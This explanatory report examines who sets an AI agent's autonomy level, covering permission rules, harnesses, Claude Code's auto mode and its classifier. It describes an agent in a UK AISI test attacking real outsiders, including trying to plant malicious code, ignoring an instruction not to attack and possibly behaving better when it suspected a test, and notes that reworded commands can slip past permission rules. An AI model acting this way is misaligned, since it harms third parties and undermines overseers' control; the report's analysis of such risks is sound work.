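# Who sets an AI agent's autonomy level: developers, deployers or end users

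## AI agents, the parties behind them and what an autonomy level is

An AI agent is a software system that uses a trained neural network, the model, to work out the steps of a task and then carries them out. It can send an email, edit a file or make a payment, while a chatbot would only describe how. An agent's autonomy level is how far it acts without its user's involvement. Some agents ask a person before every step, and others work alone for hours. Several parties help set this level, from the company that trained the model to the person who assigns the task.

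Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition requires independence, so a system that asks before every step is a borderline case. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent more loosely, as a software system that includes at least one model and takes actions in some environment. Under that definition, people can adjust how independent an agent is.

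### Model, harness, tools and environment

Agents run in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of filing receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps (read each photo, extract the amount and vendor, pick a category, submit), works through them and checks the results. If the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. It then adjusts the plan and continues until it has finished or needs something else from the person.

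Anthropic counts four components in an agent. The model supplies the reasoning. The tools are the services the agent can use, such as email or expense software; without them it could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach. The harness is the software around the model, which Anthropic describes as the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, gives a fuller definition: the harness stands between the model's output and any outside action, keeps track of the work from one model call to the next, constrains which actions go through, and handles memory and recovery outside the model.

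In rough outline, one pass through the loop begins with the harness gathering the instructions, the task and the history so far and sending them to the model. The model returns text, which may contain a request to use a tool, for example to pay an invoice. No money has moved yet. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, then runs it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. It adds the result to the history and calls the model again. Liu treats permission rules and approval gates as a separate layer, and much of what people mean by an agent's autonomy depends on the harness's check. The rest depends on the model, which can also pause for a person's input when no rule requires it, as in the hotel charge example.

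### The parties

Take an agent that pays invoices. An AI lab trains the model. A software firm builds a product around it that reads incoming invoices, matches them to purchase orders and pays the suppliers. An employer runs the product in its accounts department, where a clerk gives the agent each day's invoices. The agent pays small bills by itself and asks the clerk before any payment above 500 euros. (Anthropic has a similar rule in its receipts example, a harness that tells the model to flag anything over a hundred dollars.)

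The lab is the model developer. The software firm is the agent developer, which builds the harness and ships the agent. The employer is the deployer, because it puts the agent to work under its own authority. Someone in the employer's IT or finance department is the administrator, who controls the settings for the other employees. The clerk, who gives the agent its tasks, is the end user.

The earlier *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, names only three parties: the model developer, the system deployer and the user. The system deployer both builds and operates the larger system, which includes writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and providing the interface. For the invoice agent, this would treat the software firm and the employer as one party, although they control different settings and may well want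 them set differently.

The white paper also gives an example in which a user who does not live in Japan asks an agent to get supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have made the system more reliable, the deployer could have stopped it from acting without explicit approval, and the user could have declined to let it buy things. Any of them alone could have prevented the purchase, so it is hard to say that one party "sets" how freely an agent acts.

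One company or person can hold several of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and builds Claude Code, a coding agent, so it is both model developer and agent developer. A freelancer who installs Claude Code is deployer, administrator and end user. Several companies can also share a role. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI hosts the model and connects it to tools, while an outside developer writes the instructions and interface of a scheduling app, and both count as system deployers. A firm that further trains someone else's model on its own data takes on part of the model developer's role.

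An AI agent and the model it runs on usually come from different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that only the frontier AI companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and Chinese developers run their own models. Most of the others rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. One of the 30 is Breeze, an agent builder from the business-software company HubSpot. Business customers create agents on HubSpot's platform by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use the agents, and that the customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

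Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether human or AI. If the employer later installs a purchasing agent that passes invoices to the paying agent, the purchasing agent becomes the user. A rule to ask the user about payments above 500 euros would then no longer guarantee that a human sees them.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. That involvement can range from direct control to light supervision.

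An agent's capability, meaning how well it performs its tasks, is separate from its autonomy. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues describe internal reviews at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. They rate each agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows it to do. One of their agents finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. They judged it capable of pursuing an open-ended goal by itself but deployed it one level lower, with a human supervisor who approves consequential actions, because a bad repair can corrupt other data systems downstream. A second agent helps engineers who review some 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but the company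 lets it only advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

Two agents at one company show only that the separation is workable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers broader evidence. It measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by a user. At the 99.9th percentile, that time grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, but if capability alone drove it, each new model should have produced a jump. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The measure is rough, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so looks less autonomous, and the data come from one product used mostly for programming. Still, the smooth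 rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy simply follows from capability.

The two frameworks treat weak agents differently. Zheng and colleagues set a maximum permitted autonomy level for each capability level, so a tool that only returns results when called stays at the bottom of both scales. Feng and colleagues set no such cap. The cap probably works best as a rule for reviewers, because nothing in the software stops a careless employer from giving a poor invoice reader high autonomy by letting it pay bills unsupervised, even though it would make many wrong payments.

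Agency is a third property, which Feng and colleagues distinguish from autonomy. They use the word to mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it, leaving aside whether software has real intentions. In practice, agency depends heavily on the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can do little besides calculate. But it has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background and processes large volumes of calculations unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

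Taking away the invoice agent's access to the bank account would lower its agency, and removing the 500-euro question would raise its autonomy. An employer worried about wrong payments can adjust either one. Others combine these properties, as Shavit and colleagues do with "agenticness", which covers the complexity of the goals, the complexity of the environment, adaptability and independent execution. Only the last of these is close to autonomy, so a vendor who advertises a "more agentic" product may be telling buyers nothing about how often it will consult them.

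### Five levels

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels and name each after the role it leaves to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | Direct everything; the agent acts on its own suggestions only after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and both carry out tasks | Edit the plan directly; take over the agent's work at any time |
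| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts over long stretches, and asks for preferences and expertise | Pause the agent, comment, request changes; possibly no direct takeover |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, lacks a password or reaches a consequential action | Approve or reject; supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all decisions and works around obstacles itself | Read the activity logs; use an emergency off-switch |

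To show that autonomy levels are design choices, the paper's example varies only the user's part and keeps the model, the tools, the computer and the request the same. The user wants help understanding generative AI's economic impact in the United States. The difference between levels 3 and 4 can be small. Near the end of the job, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent picks a format itself and asks the user to approve or reject it.

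The invoice agent as described is at level 4. It pays a 480-euro bill without approval but holds a 2,300-euro bill until the clerk approves or rejects it. The same model in the same accounts department could work at level 2. Each morning the agent would draft a plan for the day's invoices and the clerk would edit it, perhaps keeping the disputed invoices and leaving the routine matching to the agent. The clerk could also take over any half-finished payment. At level 5, the agent would pay bills for 2,300 euros and 23,000 euros without approval, and the clerk could read the log afterwards or shut the whole agent down.

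These levels are coarse. If someone raises the threshold from 500 euros to 50,000, the agent is still nominally at level 4, but in a company that rarely gets a bill that large, the clerk has become an observer. The threshold is also a crude way to identify the payments that matter. If a supplier splits a 1,200-euro charge into three invoices of 400 euros, the agent never asks for approval. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem for level 4, because an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may still fail to recognise which ones are consequential.

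*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build in-house, adopts the scale, and Staufer and colleagues used it to rate their 30 agents. Chat assistants mostly fell at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Many products covered a range, so a single number for a whole product is usually wrong. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent runs from level 2 to level 4, and a customer designing an agent on a business platform works at level 1 or 2, while the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. These ratings are best treated as approximate because they are based on public documents and demos as of the end of 2025, not on tests of how the agents behave.

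Many autonomy scales borrow from the levels used for self-driving cars, but their level numbers are not equivalent. At the second level of Zheng and colleagues' scale, the agent may only give advice and a human carries out every action, while a level 2 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale does part of the work itself.

### Ceiling, default and choice

"Setting" an agent's autonomy level can mean quite different acts. Suppose the software firm builds the invoice agent so that no customer can stop it from asking for approval of payments above 10,000 euros. That limit is a ceiling, the highest autonomy that anyone further down the chain can choose. The firm ships the product with the threshold at 500 euros, which is a default that applies until someone changes it. The employer's administrator then allows clerks to move the threshold, but no higher than 2,000 euros, which is a second, lower ceiling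 that binds as long as the software enforces it. After a month of approving everything, the clerk moves the threshold to 1,500 euros, which is a choice within that ceiling.

ExxonMobil, as the deployer, fixed a ceiling on the autonomy of its two agents. Governments have begun to ask deployers to do this. Singapore's guidance recommends that organisations deploying agents limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define the checkpoints at which a human must approve, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body state the ceiling in an autonomy certificate.

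Defaults are weaker than ceilings, though people may keep them for a long time. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but the customer who creates the agent can change that, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. When Anthropic studied Claude Code use, the default was to ask before each action, though Anthropic has since changed it. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Growing trust may explain much of the increase, but Anthropic acknowledges that some of it may come from users changing the settings to match preferences they already had.

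Some products instead prevent users from lowering the autonomy level. Staufer and colleagues found that two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser Use, gave users no way to get involved once a task had started. Someone who wants Comet to check in halfway through a purchase has no setting for it. Its developer has set a minimum autonomy level, and the user can decide only which tasks to give it.

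## Whether an autonomy level belongs to the model or to the system around it

Perplexity could let people step in halfway through a Comet purchase by changing the browser's software, without retraining a model. Cases like this suggest that an autonomy level belongs to the system and not to the model inside it. The argument is short:

1. The same model can run with an approval step or without one.
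2. The harness enforces that step, and the model does not.
3. So the model alone has no autonomy level.

If an agent's autonomy level comes with the model, the lab that trained the model has already set it, and everyone else can only choose between models. If the level comes from the system around the model, the lab has little say over agents that other companies build on its model.

### What the harness enforces

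The same model can clearly run at low or high autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an example agent operating at all five levels on one model, though the example is hypothetical. AI Agent Index annotators rate Claude Code, a real product, at levels 1 to 4. In plan mode it works much like a simple chatbot, and with automatic approval on it plans and takes several steps without asking. Users switch between the two by changing a setting.

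Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that the software, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in a prompt or in a project's file of standing instructions affect what the model tries to do, but not what the software allows. An allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule requires the user's approval, and a deny rule blocks the tool. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. If someone denies a whole tool, the software removes it from the model's context.

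The employer in the invoice example could write "always ask before paying more than 500 euros" into the agent's instructions, or could put an ask rule on the payment tool. The clerk has to rely on the model to follow the instruction, but the ask rule holds the payment for the clerk's decision whatever the model produces. Harnesses often contain both kinds of limit, and they are easy to confuse. Anthropic's hundred-dollar limit for receipts is an instruction, because the harness relies on the model to flag larger amounts.

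Enforcement has gaps, though. Claude Code's rules for typed commands match the text of the command, so a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, does not catch "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends sandboxing, which restricts access to files and the network however the command is worded. Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, reviews actions. The harness still blocks actions in this mode, but a fixed list of rules no longer determines which ones it allows. If the classifier is itself a trained model, as such components usually are, the distinction between model and harness becomes less clear.

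Even with perfect enforcement, the premises don't fully support the conclusion. An approval rule forces certain stops but doesn't affect the stops a model makes unprompted. Suppose the harness holds six large payments for the clerk one morning, and the model also asks nine questions about smaller bills. The permission rules account for only six of the clerk's fifteen interventions.

### Stops that come from the model

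Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic looked at how often this happens, using 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. It had Claude sort the sessions by the complexity of the user's goal, then compared how often the agent stopped to ask for clarification with how often the user interrupted it. Both rates rose with complexity, and the agent's rose faster. On the most complex tasks the agent asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. The software vendor Cosmic, in a blog post about the study, gives figures for the most complex goals: the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

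Anthropic also grouped the reasons for stopping, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Requests for missing passwords or access made up 12%, and requests for approval before an action made up 11%. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the questions about approach fit level 3, and the requests for passwords, access or approval fit level 4. If a lab trained its next model to choose an approach by itself, many sessions would probably move from level 3 towards level 4, even if the permission rules stayed the same.

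This is good evidence that a model can lower an agent's autonomy below what the rules allow, but weaker evidence about how much of the effect comes from the model. Anthropic makes both the model and the harness, and it acknowledges that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often the agent stops. It did not run another company's model in Claude Code, or Claude in another company's harness, so the model's effect can't be separated from the harness's. Claude also did the classifying, and some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Anthropic describes autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system" and says that the model's behaviour, the user's way of supervising and the product's design together produce it.

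### Different models in the same setup

A cleaner test holds the setup fixed and changes only the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ended up running one after an incident in July 2026, when it was testing how well AI agents with internet access could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs. If both counts cover the same challenge, the other models together did so once in 79 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the project's human maintainer refused it.

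In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident in simulation. They picked up the task just before the harmful step, let different models continue it, and had a simulator invent the tools' responses so that nothing reached the real internet. They also built 100 similar new scenarios and counted how often each model took the final unsanctioned step. Mythos 5 took it in 60% of runs. Among the other Claude models, the rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5.

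So the choice of model matters a great deal even when the tools and permissions stay the same. But the models may not have differed in autonomy level. No user was there to approve actions in any of these runs, so every model was working at or near level 5 by Feng and colleagues' definition. The models differed in what they did with that freedom. The replay is therefore strong evidence against using the level to summarize how risky an agent is, but only weak evidence against the claim that the level belongs to the system.

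The ranking may not hold outside the laboratory, which matters to an employer choosing a model for its accounts department. The newer Claude models' written reasoning was much more likely to mention a suspected alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether these models behaved better because of better training or because they detected a test.

Other results from the replay support the argument about harnesses. The researchers edited the agent's running summary of its own work, adding an explicit instruction not to attack, and made 16 other edits indicating that the target was a real outsider. Mythos 5 still went ahead with the attack in 3 of 25 runs, though such an instruction would normally be in the prompt, where a model might be more likely to follow it. Mythos 5 also often went ahead in situations where, when asked separately, it answered that an attack would harm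 a real person. Asking a model where it would stop is evidently an unreliable way to find out. Järviniemi and colleagues call for test environments in which a model cannot act out of bounds even if it tries. The harness and the environment would have to enforce those limits.

### Scoring autonomy from the code

If the harness sets the autonomy level, someone should be able to determine it from the harness's code without running the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. They scored applications built on AutoGen, a popular open-source agent framework, on five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, are meant to capture the agent's possible impact, and the other three capture oversight.

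| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Runs any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host machine | Access to both the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed sequence | Flexible, up to a set limit | No limit |
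| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user on when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Much of the human-in-the-loop score depends on one parameter, the human input mode, which an AutoGen developer sets to "always", "terminate" or "never" for each agent. Three researchers scored ten applications, and their consensus was that seven never consulted the user during the work, two always did, and one did so only about stopping. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code.

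The raters agreed reasonably well, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 means chance-level agreement, 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement, so approval settings are among the easier things to read from code. It was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or further frameworks that complicate the review. The pilot was small, covering ten applications on one framework, but it shows that the method is workable.

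The method also differs from Feng and colleagues' scale because its actions and environment rows measure something closer to what they call agency. An agent that can run any code but asks before each step scores high on one row and low on another, and the five scores do not add up to a single level.

The method misses some features of the code itself. An agent set to "always" can carry on after a delay if its developer has configured an automatic reply. An agent that talks to a person may also run several sub-agents set to "never". Two of the ten applications did this in effect, since each had one sub-agent that involved a human while the others executed tasks alone. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether an agent that asks after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several search tools. The answer probably depends on what the clicks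 do.

Reading code also cannot reveal behaviour that appears only when the agent runs. Cihon and colleagues list unexpected behaviour in complex environments, adjustments to what the user types, dependence on outside data and feedback from the agent's own effects on its surroundings. They deliberately leave out attributes that depend on the model, such as how specific its goals are. A reviewer reading the invoice agent's code would find the 500-euro threshold in minutes, but not the model's tendency to query odd-looking bills. Feng and colleagues similarly object that code does not capture how user and agent interact, and propose measuring how much help an agent needs from a standby user.

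### What the AI Agent Index found

Outsiders usually cannot read an agent's code. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 agents in their Index were fully closed-source, so they based their ratings on public material. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that worked with little setup, reached at least level 2, and were either widely used or made by significant companies. Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections. Only four of the 30 gave substantive comments, so the ratings mostly reflect how outsiders read the companies' own descriptions.

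| Product type | Number | Usual levels | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | Perplexity at 2, but its Deep Research feature at 5 |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | Comet at 4 to 5, but ChatGPT Atlas at 2 to 4 |
| Enterprise, during design | 13 | 1 to 2 | Salesforce's agent designer at 1 |
| Enterprise, once deployed | the same 13 | 3 to 5 | The resulting Salesforce agent at 3 |

An enterprise agent can have one autonomy level during design and another after deployment. During design, a person at the customer's company lays out the agent on a visual canvas, choosing what triggers it, what it may do and which guardrails apply. Eight of the 13 platforms offer AI help with this, but the person makes the decisions. Once deployed, the agent may start whenever an email arrives or a database entry changes, and do the whole task with nobody involved. Staufer and colleagues name six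 products that often work this way, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, IBM watsonx and OpenAI AgentKit. HubSpot's Breeze operates at levels 1 to 3 during design and at level 5 when its agents run on automatic triggers.

Human involvement in these products comes earlier, before anyone knows which cases will come up. An administrator building the invoice agent on such a platform might spend an afternoon carefully deciding which suppliers it may pay and testing it on last month's bills. Three weeks later, a supplier's email arrives at night and the agent pays the attached invoice without the administrator reviewing it. The administrator may still think of the product as closely supervised, because they supervised it closely on the only day they worked with it.

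Automatic triggers also make it harder to identify the user. When a supplier's email starts the run, the supplier in effect makes the initial request, but an employer would not want the supplier to approve its own payment. If the rating is based on the user's involvement, the platform's customer has to decide during design who counts as the user.

An employee monitoring an agent may not even have the off-switch that level 5 is supposed to include. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a run for four of the 30 agents, three of them enterprise products (HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). Some enterprise platforms offer only a way to stop every agent at once or to withdraw the agent from use. The products may have undocumented controls, but a customer deciding whether to buy can rely only on the documents.

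The Index provides some evidence that the autonomy level belongs to the system. Its annotators could rate products without knowing exactly which model they used, and nine of the 30 products let customers choose among models from different companies. But ratings made without behavioural tests would miss most differences between models, even large ones.

If the system sets the autonomy level, safety tests of the model alone leave out much of what determines how the agent will act, which makes the Index's disclosure figures more important. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety documents for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. In the Index, 135 of 240 fields on safety and evaluation were empty. Enterprise products, whose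 agents gain the most autonomy between design and use, had the largest share of empty fields (66%).

### Three harnesses, and a model swapped overnight

Suppose three software firms build invoice agents on the same model. The first firm's harness lets the model prepare payments, and a clerk sends each one. The second firm's harness uses the 500-euro threshold. The third firm's agent starts whenever an invoice arrives and pays it with nobody to ask. These agents work at roughly levels 1, 4 and 5, respectively. If the level belonged to the model, all three would have the same level, which would be useless to the clerks.

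The model's tendency to ask questions is presumably similar in all three agents, but it can't determine the autonomy level by itself, because somebody has to answer. In the fully automatic agent, a question about a suspicious bill reaches no one, and the agent either stalls or gets an automatic reply and carries on, depending on how the firm wrote the loop. Even Anthropic cannot tell from Claude's activity what level a customer's agent runs at. It can see individual tool calls from agents that other companies build on Claude, and it estimates that 73% of those calls have a human in the loop in some way. It treats such figures as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. It also warns that an agent that looks autonomous from Anthropic's side may have a person reviewing its work later.

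Now suppose the software firm keeps the harness but replaces the model. The old model asked the clerk whenever a supplier's bank details had changed since the last invoice. The new one checks the supplier's website, finds matching details and pays. The clerk now gets two questions a day about small bills instead of ten. The 500-euro threshold and all other settings are unchanged, so a reviewer using Cihon and colleagues' method would give the agent the same scores as before.

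If the level is just the set of permission rules, it has not changed, and the clerk's emptier inbox is irrelevant. That is hard to accept, because the scale is meant to describe the user's involvement. Feng and colleagues' definition leaves some room for argument, because it depends on an agent's design and nobody set out to redesign anything. Their proposal for autonomy certificates is less ambiguous. It ties a certificate to the environment and to a specification that includes the model, prompts and tools, and a change to any of these can invalidate the certificate. They evidently count the model as part of the system whose level is being certified.

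The swap could also weaken the threshold. An enforced rule applies to any model, but only to the actions it covers. A new model that is better at finding alternatives may discover a second payment tool that nobody thought to restrict, just as "git -C . push" gets past a rule written for "git push". The old model may have kept to the threshold only because it never found another way to pay.

On balance, the autonomy level belongs to the whole running system, including the model. The original argument is sound if it means that nobody can determine the level from the model alone, but not if it means that the model has no effect on the level.

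Who can set the autonomy level depends on what it belongs to. If it belonged to the model, the model developer would set it, and an employer could change it only by switching models. If it belonged to the harness alone, the agent developer and whoever controls the settings would share control of it, and the model developer would have none. If it belongs to the whole system, the parties have different powers over it. Whoever controls the harness can enforce a ceiling, such as no payment above 500 euros without the clerk's approval. The model developer can make the model ask more or less often below that ceiling, but cannot ensure that anyone is there to answer. Whoever picks the model also changes the level, perhaps without realising it. An employer that wants its clerk to see every change of bank details should therefore have the harness enforce that, because the model may stop asking after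 an update.

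## What developers fix through training, product limits and defaults

A developer can shape how freely a released agent acts by training the model to give some people's instructions more weight than others', building limits into the product that no customer can lift, and choosing the default. Only the model developer can do the training, but whoever builds the harness sets the limits and defaults. The software firm in the invoice example therefore controls both of those, and Anthropic controls all three for Claude Code.

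### Whose instructions the model follows

The invoice agent reads text from several people who may disagree. The software firm writes the agent's standing instructions, the clerk gives it tasks, and a supplier might write "pay today, no approval needed" in an email. AI labs publish documents describing whom they train their models to obey when instructions conflict.

OpenAI's document is the Model Spec. In the versions from late 2025, it ranks instructions in five levels:

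1. Root: OpenAI's rules that nobody can override.
2. System: OpenAI's rules that OpenAI itself can vary between products, but that developers and users cannot override.
3. Developer: instructions from the company that builds on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using the product.
5. Guideline: default behaviour that a developer or user can change, even by implication.

Emails, web pages and tool results have no authority of their own. OpenAI also wants the model to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, including which side tasks it may take on and what costs are acceptable.

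Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells it to trust Anthropic, "operators" (the businesses and individuals who build on Claude) and users, roughly in that order, though Anthropic does not want a strict ranking. An operator can change or restrict Claude's default behaviour and decide whether users may adjust it, but cannot give users more permission than it has itself. Users keep a few protections against the operator. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell them what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI similarly lets a business customer, within OpenAI's rules, narrow what its users may ask for or leave it open.

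Suppose the firm instructs the model to ask before paying more than 500 euros, and the clerk types "stop asking me about anything under 3,000". Under both documents, the model should keep asking unless the firm has let clerks raise the limit. If the clerk instead types "ask me about every payment", the model should normally comply, because the firm never required it to pay small bills without asking. Anthropic explicitly says Claude should be warier of requests to loosen its behaviour than of requests to be more careful.

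Neither ranking lists the employer separately. The model gives the employer's wishes the firm's authority only if the firm's software puts them into the standing instructions. Otherwise, it treats them as coming from another user.

Training of this kind makes a model likely to obey but doesn't guarantee it, as Mythos 5 showed in the UK AISI replay. A firm that needs the 500-euro stop to work every time still needs to build it into the harness.

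### Limits that customers cannot lift

Claude Code's permission modes range from Manual, which asks before most actions, to bypassPermissions, which skips nearly all checks. In late September 2026, bypassPermissions still had a few fixed checks. For example, Claude Code asked the user before running a command to delete a critical location, such as the whole home directory, according to that month's version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

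Other limits determine who can raise the autonomy level and from where. A user can't switch to bypassPermissions from a session that started without it. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't run in that mode with full administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox. Cloud sessions don't offer the mode at all. Claude Code also ignores a project's own settings file if it selects auto mode or bypassPermissions, so a programmer who downloads a stranger's code can't have either mode turned on by that file.

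Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, and sessions then start in Manual. A developer that runs part of its product remotely can lower the autonomy of many customers' agents at once, without waiting for them to install an update.

A developer can also loosen a limit. A later version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described a way for users to switch off the prompt for dangerous deletions in bypassPermissions mode. The prompt had been a ceiling in September, but it was now a default that users could change. Similarly, the invoice firm's customers can't lift its ceiling of 10,000 euros, but the firm can in its next release.

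### How Claude Code stopped asking by default

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked new users for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this default "purposefully conservative" and introduced auto mode on 24 March as an opt-in preview for Team customers. Anthropic extended it to the Pro plan in May and to all users on 10 July. On 7 August it announced that auto mode would become the default a week later. It argued that people approve almost every prompt, often by reflex, and that in its own experiment the automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than human testers.

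In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, apart from some protected locations. It still applies the user's permission rules, but it sets aside very broad ones, such as a rule allowing every Python command, because they could let almost anything through. Most shell commands, web requests and actions outside the project go to the classifier, a separate model that reviews them.

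Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the result is to block, the classifier reviews the same material again and reasons before answering. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations, which might sway the classifier towards approval, and the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

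The second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The full process missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases Anthropic collected in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

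Fifty-two cases is a small sample, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fell from 12% to 7% after the company strengthened the classifier. Those attacks were built to find weaknesses, so neither figure measures the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

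When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In a scripted run, there may be nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended the run in that case, but by September Anthropic had changed it to skip the blocked action and let the agent keep working.

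Auto mode removes most of the approvals that the harness would otherwise require. It also nudges Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, so users probably get fewer of those too.

### Who was switched, and what has happened since

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had set a different default kept it, although Claude Code could ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Defaults that Team administrators had set for their organisation also stayed in place. Everyone else just got a notice, so Anthropic put the question only to people who had already shown that they could find the setting.

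Enterprise customers, API users and those using Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock stayed on Manual for now. Anthropic said it wanted to give administrators time to review the change. Cost may also have mattered to these customers, since each classifier call counted towards their bill. Anthropic had already stopped charging customers on other plans for these calls.

Anthropic removed most of those charges on 19 September. From 28 September, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider started in auto mode unless someone had configured something else. The next day, Anthropic also made auto mode the default for some scripted runs, which often have no user present.

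Auto mode then spread beyond programming. On 21 October Anthropic turned it on by default in Claude Science wherever it was available. The next day the company announced that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would follow within a week, and said it would email enterprise administrators before their organisations switched.

A smaller change on 4 November matters more for the software firm. When a developer uses Claude Code's guided setup to create an agent on Anthropic's platform, Anthropic now gives its built-in tools a policy called "Judge risky actions" unless the developer asks for something else. A firm that built its invoice agent this way would inherit the model developer's default and could pass it on to customers who have never heard of the setting.

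### Automated reviewers at Cursor and OpenAI

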